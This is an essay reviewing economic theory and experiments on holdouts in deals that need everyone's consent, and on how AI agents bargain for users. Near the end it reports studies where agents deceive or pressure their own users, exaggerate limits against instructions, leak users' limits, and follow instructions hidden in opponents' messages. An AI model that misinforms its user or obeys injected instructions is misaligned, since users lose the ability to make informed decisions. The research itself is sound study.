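| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |

If a project needs consent from a hundred people, it goes from very likely to succeed to almost hopeless when the cost of refusing falls from £140 to £60, even though 95% of them still say yes. An AI agent that does the paperwork for pennies would reduce that cost much further.

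A deal that needs everyone's consent can fail even when nobody is holding out strategically. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, by Kominers and Weyl, considers a buyer who needs all of a hundred sellers to agree and whose offers are generous enough that each accepts with probability 0.95. The buyer succeeds less than 1% of the time, because at least one seller will almost surely find the offer too low. Agents could therefore make deals fail without any dishonesty, by prompting people to raise sincere objections they would otherwise have let pass.

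The model leaves out some things that would make the deal less likely to fail. A developer who meets one refusal can raise the offer to that owner, although the other owners' agents may soon learn of it and ask for the same. Refusals may also cluster. If all hundred owners use the same AI model and it reacts to an offer the same way for each, they may all accept or all refuse. With a 1% chance of a joint refusal, the deal survives 99% of the time instead of 37%. But a shared AI model that usually refuses would block nearly every deal.

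Only blocking refusals follow this formula. If 5% of people keep their own records out of a medical dataset of 100 people, the researchers still have about 95 records. The loss is proportional to the number of separable refusals, and no single one ruins the project. However, the missing 5% may differ from the rest in ways that bias the research.

Capacity-consuming claims are different because each one adds a little work. Suppose 2,000 households can comment on a planning application and each letter takes an official half an hour. If 0.5% of households write, the work takes five hours, and if 10% write, it takes a hundred. The workload rises steadily until the staff have no time left, and then the queue grows. The table applies to such claims only where a single one can delay a project long enough to stop it from going ahead.

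### Ways round the veto

Relaxing some of the theorems' assumptions helps. One assumption is that the organiser of a deal cannot predict what people want. If the buyer of the farms knew that ten farmers valued their farms at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, offering each farmer that value would secure all ten farms for a total of 55.

Even rough clues can be enough in theory. Suppose people who dislike a scheme usually have neighbours who dislike it too. The organiser can attach a bet to each person's report, so that someone who reports disliking the scheme wins money if the neighbours also object and loses money if they don't. An honest objector expects to break even, while someone who pretends to object expects to lose. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean worked out when such bets succeed. As Kosenok and Severinov (2008) describe the result, under those conditions the organiser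 can make the efficient decision, keep participation voluntary and take the whole gain.

Lehrer and Neeman doubted that this could work in large groups, because the organiser would need to know what each person believes about every other person. They expected a system for collecting and comparing these beliefs to be very expensive. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2000, because personal agents that have read years of their users' messages could estimate both preferences and beliefs at little cost.

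But the predictions would have to be extremely good. If each offer has a 1% chance of falling short of what its recipient needs, a hundred owners all accept only 37% of the time. The method also disadvantages the people whose data it uses. The farmers in the example receive exactly what their farms are worth to them, and the buyer keeps the full gain of 35. Krier suggests privacy technologies that would let agents communicate preferences without exposing the underlying data. These could keep a farmer's messages secret, but the farmer would still gain nothing from an offer that matches their lowest acceptable price. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold some information to get better prices, and a farmer's agent would have the same reason to do so.

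A majority rule drops the unanimity requirement instead. Suppose the buyer offers each of the hundred farmers 6, and the sale goes ahead for everyone if more than half accept. On average 60 farmers accept, and the vote passes about 97% of the time. One stubborn farmer can no longer stop the airfield, and a farmer who refuses by overstating what the farm is worth rarely changes the result. But about 40 farmers have to sell for less than their farms are worth to them, and some lose 4.

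Kominers and Weyl note that landowners in eighteenth-century Britain voted on whether to enclose farmland. They add that a vote doesn't measure how much each person cares, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know roughly how values are spread. Compulsion also affects which projects people propose. If owners are most attached to the most valuable sites, a buyer who can force a sale at a standard price will tend to pick the sites where a sale does most harm. A majority can also block a good project. Lehrer and Neeman cite work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showing that most voters may reject a reform that would benefit most of them, because they don't know in advance who will gain. Kominers and Weyl's proposal, called Concordance, combines a group decision with taxes on people whose reports change the decision.

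Competition between sellers can leave everyone's rights intact, but how well it works depends on which sellers the buyer can replace. A company that needs one plot in each of ten districts, with ten owners to choose from in each, succeeds about 99% of the time even if each owner is as likely to refuse as to accept. It fails only if all ten owners in the same district refuse.

Competition between whole sites is weaker. If the buyer of the ten farms can try ten different sites and offers 9 per farm at each, the chance that at least one site is complete rises from 35% to nearly 99%. For the larger airfield, with a hundred farms per site, even a hundred sites give only about a 0.3% chance, and the buyer would need some 26,000 sites for a 50% chance. More generally, Kominers and Weyl prove that if the number of sites grows only in proportion to the number of owners on each, the chance of success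 still falls to zero. These results concern sincere refusals. Alternative sites should reduce strategic refusals more, since an owner who asks too much may lose the sale to another site. In a laboratory experiment, Winn and McCarter (2016) found that deals rarely failed when the buyer had a substitute site, even a less valuable one.

Changing what the buyer needs can be more effective than adding sites. American regulators wanted to buy back broadcasting frequencies for mobile networks, which need frequencies that lie next to each other, so one broadcaster in the middle of a block could spoil it by refusing to sell. Under a proposal called repacking, the regulator could move the remaining broadcasters to other frequencies. A single refusal would then no longer block the purchase, because the regulator would only need enough sellers from anywhere in the range. If it needs about half of the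 broadcasters, it will almost certainly succeed once each is comfortably more than 50% likely to accept. Repacking is still partly compulsory, because a broadcaster who refuses to sell may have to move.

Krier also expects agents to form coalitions. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly band together and quote a factory one price for accepting its pollution. To the factory, this looks like a two-party bargain, where the losses are modest. But the coalition still has to work out how much each resident needs. Each has a reason to exaggerate, and anyone who can stay out and bargain alone keeps a veto.

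Repeated dealing also restrains people, though less formally. An owner who holds out for an extravagant sum today may find that neighbours are less helpful next year, or that developers avoid the street. A landlord who expects to sell many plots over a lifetime has an incentive to seem reasonable. The restraint is weak for someone who will sell one house and move away. Repeated dealing could even encourage holding out if one company supplies the agents for thousands of owners. Even if each owner sells only once, the company negotiates every week and may profit from a reputation for agents that never back down.

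### Friction as a signal of how much people care

If unanimous consent is so fragile, friction has probably helped keep some deals alive by discouraging people who didn't care much from using their vetoes. One reader of Krier's essay objected, in a comment on the Cosmos Institute blog, that some transaction costs are useful because people's willingness to bear them reveals something about what they really want.

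The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the general argument in 1982, writing about welfare benefits. A tedious application wastes applicants' time, but it may deter people who need little help more than people who need a lot. The money then reaches those in greatest need, which may be worth the wasted time.

Objections can work the same way. Suppose a new building would cost ten residents £500 each in lost light and another 990 residents £2 each in extra traffic. When writing a letter takes an evening that people value at £30, only the ten write, and the council can infer that each of them stands to lose at least £30. When an agent writes the letter for 12p, all thousand may object. The average loss behind a letter drops from £500 to about £7, and the council will struggle to tell which ten residents have a serious complaint. Detailed accounts of distress may not help,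 because an agent can write one even for somebody who barely minds.

The effort of refusing shut out people short of time or confidence, and it did little to stop strategic holdouts with large sums at stake. A co-owner who might extract £50,000 by refusing to sign will readily spend an evening on it. Removing that effort should therefore matter most where many people each have a small stake, because an evening's work was enough to keep most of them from refusing.

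Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to reintroduce friction deliberately, for example by charging for each post. A fee can discourage trivial claims without taking up people's time, and the money can go towards handling the claims that remain. But £30 is much harder for a poor resident to pay than for a rich one, so whether people make a claim would also depend on what they can afford.

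## Laboratory experiments on holdouts among people

The theorems about unanimous deals describe people who calculate perfectly. It is hard to tell from real negotiations how often ordinary people bluff when they hold a veto, because sincere and strategic refusals look alike. Winn, McCarter and DeSantis (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, imagine a hotel developer who needs 20 plots. The last owner says he wants to live out his life in his childhood home. Even if he later sells for twice the price, an observer learns little about whether he was bluffing, because a sincere owner may also sell for enough money.

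Economists get around this problem by assigning each plot a value themselves. In a typical experiment, one student plays the buyer and two to four others play sellers. Each seller is privately told what their plot is worth, say 80 points. Sellers who keep their plots are paid that value in cash, and those who sell are paid the sale price. The buyer profits only by acquiring every plot. If a seller whose plot is worth 80 points refuses an offer of 90, the experimenter knows that the refusal is strategic.

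### Holding out is common, but most deals survive

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, tested six versions of the game, varying the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under every procedure and was profitable on average. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds, and less aggressively when delay cost them money. But with several rounds, nearly all the deals eventually went through, so groups earned more overall than with a single round, even after delay costs.

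Later experiments mostly had similar results. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) reviewed about ten of them in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, the full paper behind the brief about the hotel, and found an average failure rate of 9.8%, ranging from 0% to 59.4%. They explain that a holdout earns nothing extra unless the sale eventually happens, so sellers who ask for more usually keep negotiating. Most of the early experiments gave sellers a cost of selling and no value for keeping their plots, as Winn and McCarter point out, so sellers could earn money only by getting a high price. That probably encouraged haggling and made walking away less attractive.

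In Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2011), *The holdout problem and urban sprawl*, one buyer faced between one and four sellers and earned less as the number of sellers rose. Delay costs reduced holding out but left both sides with less money. Competition between sellers worked better than delay costs. When the buyer needed only two of three plots, all 64 groups reached a deal, in fewer than two rounds on average. Isaac, Kitchens and Portillo (2016) let whole sites compete, which more than doubled the rate at which buyers assembled the land.

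*Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) found that when two sellers bargained in turn, the first had the advantage if either did. This happened in the versions where each sale was binding whether or not the other went through. Most sellers also preferred to go first. Conventional wisdom holds that the last seller has the strongest position, because once the buyer has paid for every other plot, those plots are worth little without the last one, and its owner can demand most of the remaining gain. The test was narrow, since everybody knew everybody's values and delay cost nothing, but it casts doubt on the simple advice to wait until the others have signed.

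### Low offers from buyers

*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017) provides the best evidence against blaming sellers for holdouts. The experiment used 150 students in 135 negotiations, 45 under each of three sets of rules. In each negotiation, a buyer valued a pair of plots at 100 to 250 points, and each of the two sellers valued their plot at 50 to 100. Nobody knew the others' values. The buyer made offers for up to five rounds, which the sellers could only accept or reject, and each round without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by 5%.

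Under the first set of rules, buyers could only negotiate. Under the second, they could force a sale, as a government does through compulsory purchase (eminent domain in American law). The price then depended on a contest that imitated a court case, and each side could improve its chances by spending more. The third set banned forced sales but gave the buyer a substitute plot worth 80% as much as the pair.

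| | Negotiation only | Compulsory purchase | Substitute plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus lost | 18.8% | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Share of the amount at risk that groups captured | 46% | 69% | 65% |
| Sellers' refusals that were strategic | 22.6% | 4.3% | 6.7% |

The surplus in the first row is everything the group could have earned, including what the plots were already worth to the sellers. The other two rows come from the 2016 working paper, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones.

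Compulsory purchase nearly eliminated delay, but the parties spent most of the savings in court. In theory each side should have spent 5 points on a contest, but on average they spent about 16. Buyers also forced some sales of land that was worth more to its owners. The second row of the table makes compulsory purchase look better, because it measures earnings on a scale from the worst result a group could have reached to the best. Winn and McCarter consider that measure too lenient, since the worst possible result includes spending almost everything in court. On either measure, a mediocre substitute did about as well as compulsory purchase or better, without forcing anyone to sell.

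Much of the loss under plain negotiation came from buyers who offered too little, which Winn and McCarter call "buyer holdout". A buyer who valued the pair at 175 points and had only one round would maximise expected profit by offering each seller 75. This offer accepts a lower chance of a deal in exchange for a bigger profit, and both sellers would agree to it only a quarter of the time. Yet 60% of buyers' final offers were below this benchmark, by 15 points on average. When sellers held out strategically, the offers they refused were only about 8 points above their values. Four of the nine worthwhile deals that failed involved no strategic refusal.

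The comparison probably understates the sellers' strategic refusals somewhat. Winn and McCarter count a refusal as strategic only if the offer was above the seller's value, so if a buyer never offers that much, they can miss sellers who would also have refused better offers. Some of the delay was nobody's fault, because in 13 of the 45 negotiations the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, and no deal could have benefited both sides.

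Sellers were more stubborn in the tax experiments by DeSantis and colleagues, where four sellers could chat among themselves. Without any special tax, 48.3% of them refused an offer worth more than their plot. They even refused about two-thirds of the offers that were high enough to profit any seller, whatever the plot was worth. But in a market experiment with private information, Comola and Fafchamps (2025) found that buyers bargained harder than sellers and that efficiency suffered. Neither side is consistently to blame, and a rule that only weakened the right to refuse would leave buyers free to keep making low offers, perhaps through their own agents.

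### Information and conditional contracts

A buyer who needs four plots and purchases them one at a time risks paying for three and never getting the fourth. A contingent contract removes that risk because it binds no one until every seller has signed. *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012) tested such contracts in groups of one buyer and four sellers, who had 12 minutes to make a deal and could message each other. Holding out reliably destroyed a large part of the possible gains. Contingent contracts helped groups reach agreement but did not make buyers significantly better off.

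One possible reason is that sellers colluded more under contingent contracts, which Collins and Isaac found by having two assistants sort the messages by type. One seller, for example, told another to raise the minimum to 300 each next time. Collins and Isaac speculate that sellers were readier to act together because these contracts let them split the earnings more equally. However, the amount of collusion in a negotiation did not predict the buyer's profit. Public information also tended to reduce the buyer's profit. If agents can work out or exchange what each party stands to gain, that openness may help sellers raise their demands as well as help everyone agree on a price.

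Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which a sale went ahead if enough owners accepted, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. Each owner therefore hoped the others would sell. The experiment added a bonus for owners who accepted when too few others did. An owner who expects the sale to fail then does better by accepting, so universal refusal cannot last. By the second half of the sessions, owners made 35% more sales with the bonus than without it, and groups reached the required number of acceptances nearly twice as often.

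Owners outside the laboratory may have a similar reason not to sell, because a new development can raise the value of the houses next to it. *Land-Assembly and Externalities* reports experiments in which such gains for owners who did not sell made land assembly less successful.

### Taxing the price an owner names

Another approach is to tax owners more when they exaggerate what their property is worth. DeSantis and colleagues tested two such taxes with 210 students in groups of four sellers. Each seller's plot was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 in play money, and the buyer valued all four together at between $300,000 and $1.25 million. One tax reset a plot's taxable value to the highest offer its owner had rejected. Under the other, owners declared a price, paid tax on it and had to sell if the buyer could afford all four declared prices. The tax formula was meant to make honesty the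 best strategy for an owner acting alone.

| | Ordinary property tax | Tax on rejected offers | Tax on declared prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who held out | 48.3% | 51.7% | 94.2% |
| Worthwhile deals completed | 50% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Possible gains captured | 41.1% | 50.2% | 92.3% |

The tax on rejected offers did not reduce the number of holdouts, but it halved the average amount they held out for. Buyers gave up early in only 4% of the worthwhile negotiations, compared with 25% under the ordinary tax. The increase in total gains was not statistically significant because the additional deals were mostly small.

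The tax on declared prices failed at its main purpose, since nearly everyone declared too much. The deals still went through because there was enough money to cover the exaggeration. If we exclude one group that asked for at least $1 million per plot, holdouts overstated their prices by about $42,000 each, or $168,000 for a group of four, while the average worthwhile deal had $379,000 to divide. The same exaggeration would have prevented most deals with little to divide, like the airfield that was worth 9 per farm.

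The buyer in this version was also a computer program, which always bought when the total price was below its value. There was only one round, so nobody lost money through delay. These features may explain more of the improvement than the tax does. A follow-up, *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022), compared self-assessment taxes with a control in which sellers also declared prices but the declarations did not affect their taxes. The taxes' benefits were either statistically insignificant or temporary. Groups still completed many more deals than in earlier experiments with costly delay or limits on the buyer's funds, which suggests that most of the improvement came from replacing haggling with a single declaration.

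The sellers also largely missed a chance to avoid the tax by colluding. If each of the four plots is worth $125,000 and everyone declares honestly, each owner pays $93,750 in tax and is left with $31,250, before a rebate that doesn't depend on what they declared. If all four instead declare about $417,000 each, the total exceeds anything the buyer could pay, so they keep their plots, owe no tax and are each left with the full $125,000. The owners had 20 minutes to chat and a tool that drew graphs of the tax, but only three of the 30 groups discussed how collusion could lower their taxes, and only one realised that it could eliminate them. Four capable AI agents given the tax formula would probably find this strategy in seconds.

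### From students to agents

Students who miss a loophole in a tax formula are a poor guide to what software would do with it. Other human weaknesses also helped deals go through. In Winn and McCarter's negotiations without compulsory purchase, a third of those in which the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer still ended in a sale. Sellers accepted less than their plots were worth to them, most likely to avoid the cost of further delay. An agent given its user's reservation value could avoid that mistake, so agents might prevent some bad deals as well as some good ones. People also use threats sparingly. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could bind themselves in advance to reject certain offers. They used this power, but less than theory predicts. Ana's standing order for the fence would be the same sort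 of commitment.

Honesty may be the most important difference. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem While Preserving Property Rights* (Schäfer, 2017) reviews experiments in which a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item. In one, pairs captured about 80% of the possible gains without talking first, 77% after exchanging anonymous written messages, and 94% after meeting face to face. In another, where partners were not anonymous, pairs who communicated captured 98%, whether they wrote or met. People seem to be more truthful with someone they can identify.

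Schäfer tested this with 88 students, who decided in pairs whether to accept a political reform. The reform cost some of them 80 points and the others nothing, and anyone could claim compensation by pretending to be in the first group. If the students had cared only about money, about a quarter of those with no costs would have been honest. Instead, 38 out of 66 were honest when they simply chose whether to demand compensation, and 51 were honest when a false claim meant sending their partner the message "The reform costs me 80 Taler". Every student played the second version after the first, so practice may account for part of the increase. Still, if people hesitate to lie to a partner, an agent that handles the conversation means they no longer have to do it themselves.

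These experiments also leave out much of what people use their rights for. Most had no more than four sellers, too few to test the theorems about large groups. Nearly all studied blocking refusals, and the sellers had only money at stake, whereas a real owner may have lived on the plot, and someone who refuses to release medical records may be unwilling to do so at any price. Delay in the laboratory also often cost the holdout money, while delay over a planning objection does not cost the objector money.

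## Experiments in which AI agents bargain and vote for someone else

Researchers now run many bargaining experiments with AI agents in the students' seats. The one closest to the holdout problem gives three agents a veto each. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one language model play the representatives of three groups and told each representative to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly asks for a plan. Another, the proposer, picks the only plan that goes to a vote. All three then vote, and a single no leaves every group with a fallback payoff. In one game, the groups stood to receive these points:

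| Plan | Proposer's group | Group that made the request | Third group | Groups better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| P2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |

The second representative asked for P1, which would have benefited everyone. The proposer instead offered P2, which would have given its own group 77 points and left the second group 9 points worse off. The second representative voted no and the other two voted yes, so all three groups got the fallback. Anyone who saw only the votes would take the second group for a holdout, without knowing it had asked for P1. The proposer's group also lost out, because it got 41 points when P4 would have given it 57 and given the second group a reason to vote yes.

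The main experiment consisted of 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that a plan needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, as in the last column of the table. The groups agreed on a plan that helped everyone in 31 of the 60 games when the proposer saw these counts, and in 6 when it didn't.

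The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and representatives vetoed all 83 offers that would have lost their own group points. None of the vetoes was strategic. In 16 of the 37 agreements, the proposer had replaced the requested plan with one that gave the requesting group less, and that group's representative still voted yes. The deals failed because of the proposals, much as low offers from buyers caused many of the losses in the experiments with students. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so even with the extra column, the proposer did little better than if it had chosen at random. Putting the requested plan to the vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games.

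AI agents may still hold out strategically in other settings, because this game gave them little reason to. There was one final offer, so a representative who voted down a good plan would only have hurt its own group. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly finds that agents in matching markets come closer to the result the designer intended when the rule is strategy-proof. Ali's voters also saw their payoff under the plan next to their payoff under the fallback, and Ali had picked the model partly for its voting, requiring it to reject all six losing offers in a preliminary test.

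Most importantly, nobody could ask for payment. Suppose the points in the table were money. P2, which has the largest total of the four plans, would give the proposer's group and the third group a combined 65 points more than the fallback and leave the second group only 9 points worse off. The two winners could pay the second group 10 points, and everyone would gain. But the second group could also refuse until the other two paid it 40 or 60.

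Ali also compared voting rules, using an older model, GPT-4.1, and 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which helped everyone, and Ali held two votes per game under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two of the 24 passed, and both helped everyone. The veto protected every group from loss, but in the other 22 votes it left them all with the fallback, even though a plan that was better for everyone was available. The other representatives made 24 counteroffers under unanimity and never proposed that plan.

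### Asking for more when values are private

Agents have more opportunity to bluff when they don't know each other's payoffs. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a trading game in which three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for the other colours. Players take turns to propose a swap, which goes ahead if either of the other two accepts. After 216 people had played, two language models and a purpose-built statistical program played from the same starting positions, each against copies of itself.

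In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and their copies readily accepted. The statistical program asked for more chips than it offered and had many offers rejected, but it captured the largest share of the gains across the versions of the game, between 74% and 80%.

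The program's high demands did little damage because it accepted any swap that left it better off. A refusal also did little to block a swap, because the proposer needed only one of the other two players to accept. The language models date from 2024, so their generosity is weak evidence of how current agents behave.

Later models bargain harder. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a supplier negotiated a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and a buyer with high demand might get a better price by pretending it was low. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before the cost of delay. But they took about three rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25, and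 they kept only 66% of the gains once the cost of delay was included.

Some of the agents did bluff. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' strategies turn by turn and found that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation. They bluffed least when delay was most costly to them, which is when they should have bluffed most, so they were not calculating their bluffs very well.

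Sellers earned more by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the two swapped roles, and the seller earned $931 on average instead of $680. Every negotiation between them still ended in a deal. The agents' instructions mattered even more. The prompt gave each side a number for how quickly a deal lost value with delay, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. Whoever writes the prompt can choose the number, so a user in a hurry could tell an agent that a deal loses almost no value with delay, and the agent would bargain as if that were true.

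The newest models also take full advantage of a strong position. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as buyers and sellers. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for the buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing. One contract lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 or ignore that price and make a lower offer, so in theory it gives the seller no protection. In an earlier experiment with people, sellers made the investment in 67.2% of pairs under this contract, but none of the 288 AI sellers did.

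The sellers were right not to invest. When Yao and colleagues told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the product, the buyers offered at most $1,000 for it. Sellers in a weak position were just as calculating, and accepted offers of $1,000 or even $0 for the unadapted product. In a further experiment, removing the instruction to maximise profit changed none of the investment results.

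Economists call this problem hold-up. It involves two parties, and in this experiment both knew all the figures. But a developer who has already bought nine of ten plots is in a similar position to a seller who has already invested. If the last owner's agent could make a final demand and bargained as these buyers did, it would probably ask for nearly everything the tenth plot was worth to the developer.

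Agents can also lose good deals by pushing for a better price. In an experiment from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked. Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed. For all ten models in the study, sellers added more to their costs when they had full information.

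This complicates one possible way around a veto. A developer who can predict every owner's reservation value can in theory make each an acceptable offer. But the owners' agents may be able to estimate what the project is worth to the developer, and if both sides then try to take most of the gain, better information could cause more deals to fail.

### Keeping to the user's wishes

An agent's refusal is sincere only if it matches what the user would accept, so it matters how faithfully the agent represents its user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked from a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could consult the user and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The comparison covered 11,200 runs of seven two-party games with eight models. With a user present, agents earned 13.7% more on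 average and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9.

They also exaggerated more, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of runs, up from 2.92%. In one run, the user described a figure as a target, not a minimum, and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such agents can bargain strategically on behalf of a sincere user, against the user's instructions. Exaggeration correlated only weakly with earnings (0.08), so the user gains little from it.

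Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of runs. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. When the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misbehaved towards the user in 8.6% of runs. Someone who approves a refusal because of a false report has not made an informed decision. Another AI model simulated all the users, and agents may treat real people differently. The agents with a user also had to ask for the user's preferences, so the two groups differed in more than the user's presence.

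Other agents make the opposite mistake and give away their user's limit. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in simulated disputes and sales, such as refund claims, medical bills and second-hand goods. A simulated user set a limit, and a scripted opponent offered that limit if the agent revealed it. Individual models revealed it in 2% to 80% of cases. In a dispute with an internet provider, one agent asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if they could not agree on at least $145, and the provider gave $145.

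An agent that can't keep its user's limit secret will not be an effective strategic holdout, and it may not be good at sincere refusal either. The models accepted terms worse than the user's limit in 1% to 26% of cases. When the other side hid an instruction in a message, such as to accept the deal or reveal identity details, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases.

Liu's results also show why users may not want an honest agent. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the gain available to its user, and adding one sentence that revealed the user's limit reduced this to zero. The scripted opponent was harsher than most AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a disclosed limit. Liu tested no leading commercial models and mostly turned off extended reasoning, so the best current agents may leak far less.

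*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) returned to the chip-trading game with 243 human players in groups of three. Each person played three games with different kinds of AI help. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own idea, and a Delegate made the move itself, which the player could not stop. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three assistants.

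Groups of people without AI had captured 54% of the possible gains in the earlier study. Access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with 1 for the Advisor and 3 for the Coach. Even the Delegate's effect could be chance, because it is not significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison group also came from a separate experiment. Despite the Delegate's larger estimated gain, 44% of players said they would choose the Advisor for another game and only 19% the Delegate, and many wanted to keep control.

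When players made the final decision, they often ignored the AI's proposals or changed them back towards the usual even swaps. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". Time pressure may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds for a proposal and the AI used about ten of them. If people also filter an agent's threats, requiring their approval could reduce strategic refusals. But the AI's proposals in this game were mostly good for both sides, and nobody held a veto. People might be less inclined to overrule an agent that advised them to wait for a higher price.

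### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given many agents a veto over the same deal and let each ask for payment. Ali's agents could block a plan but couldn't ask for money. The agents in the trading and supply experiments could ask for better terms, but a refusal stopped only their own trade. We therefore don't yet know how often agents would hold out strategically, or how quickly the problem would grow with the number of people they represent.

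In a suitable experiment, each farmer in the airfield example could have an agent that is told what the farm is worth to its owner, from 1 to 10. The airfield would be worth 11 per farm. A simple program would play the buyer, because an AI buyer might make low offers that confuse the results. The program would first offer 6 per farm, then raise its offer to anyone who refuses, up to a limit of 10 that it doesn't reveal. Agents could also propose a price.

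If every agent is sincere, the sale always goes through, because 10 is enough for every owner. Any failure must come from a mistake or from an agent that refused an offer that was enough for its user. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of farms would show how much damage a few such refusals can do. A pilot with three or four agents could easily miss the problem, because refusals that rarely block a deal in a small group can block most deals that need a hundred consents. Liang and Xu's nearly 10,000 negotiations suggest that a large experiment is practical.

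The instructions should vary too. Some agents would receive only a description of the farm and its value, some would be told to get the best price, and some would be told to accept any offer above the owner's minimum. If the first group held out as often as the second, the tendency to hold out would come from the model, without users asking for it. A version in which real owners, with their own money at stake, had to approve each refusal would test whether they stop their agents from holding out. Groups of people bargaining without agents would provide a baseline.

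Two further variations would bring the experiment closer to real cases. One would let agents sign contracts that bind nobody until everyone has agreed. Such contracts helped groups of students reach deals, but agents may find them harder to use, since *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents that negotiate their own contracts perform poorly when the parties' positions are unequal. The other variation would let agents refuse, ask for payment and withdraw the refusal at no cost, as residents can when they object to a planning application.

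## Experiments on whether AI agents report preferences truthfully

When agents haggle, it is hard to say what counts as a lie. An owner who would sell for £300,000 may open at £450,000, and most buyers expect that. Dishonesty is easier to measure when each agent submits a single report, such as a ranking or a bid, and a fixed rule determines the result. The experimenter gives the agent its true preferences and can then count every departure from them. Most of these experiments concern school places and auctions. None gives an agent a veto, but an agent faces a similar choice about whether to report truthfully when a developer asks for its user's minimum price.

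### How the rules work

Suppose three schools have one place each. Dev and Ella both like North best, then South, then West. Finn likes South best, then West, then North. North gives Dev priority over Ella, and South gives Ella priority over Finn.

Under the Boston rule, named after the city whose schools once used it, every child first applies to the school at the top of their list, and each school permanently accepts its highest-priority applicant. Rejected children then apply to their second choices, which may already be full. If all three children list their true preferences, Dev gets North and Finn gets South. Ella is rejected by North and ends up at West because South is already full. If she falsely lists South first, South accepts her instead of Finn, and she gets her second choice rather than her third.

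Deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof for the children, removes Ella's reason to lie. Schools hold applicants provisionally and drop them if someone with higher priority applies later. Ella can try North first, apply to South when North rejects her, and still displace Finn there.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £40 should bid £40. If they bid £30, they could lose to a rival who bids £35, even though they would have been willing to pay that price. If they bid £50, they could beat a rival who bids £45 and have to pay £45 for something worth £40 to them.

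### Truth-telling under five matching rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* reports an experiment in which five agents, based on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, competed for five places. The prompt explained the rule for assigning places without saying whether truthful reporting was the best strategy, and told each agent to get the highest place it could on its true preference list. The agents also knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies easier to spot. An agent counted as truthful only if it submitted its exact true list.

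The experiment also covered three other rules. Under random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in random order from the places that remain. Top trading cycles lets applicants swap places at schools where they have priority. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance starts with deferred acceptance, then cancels any priority that kept another applicant out of a school without getting its holder in.

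| Rule | Strategy-proof | Truthful agents | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
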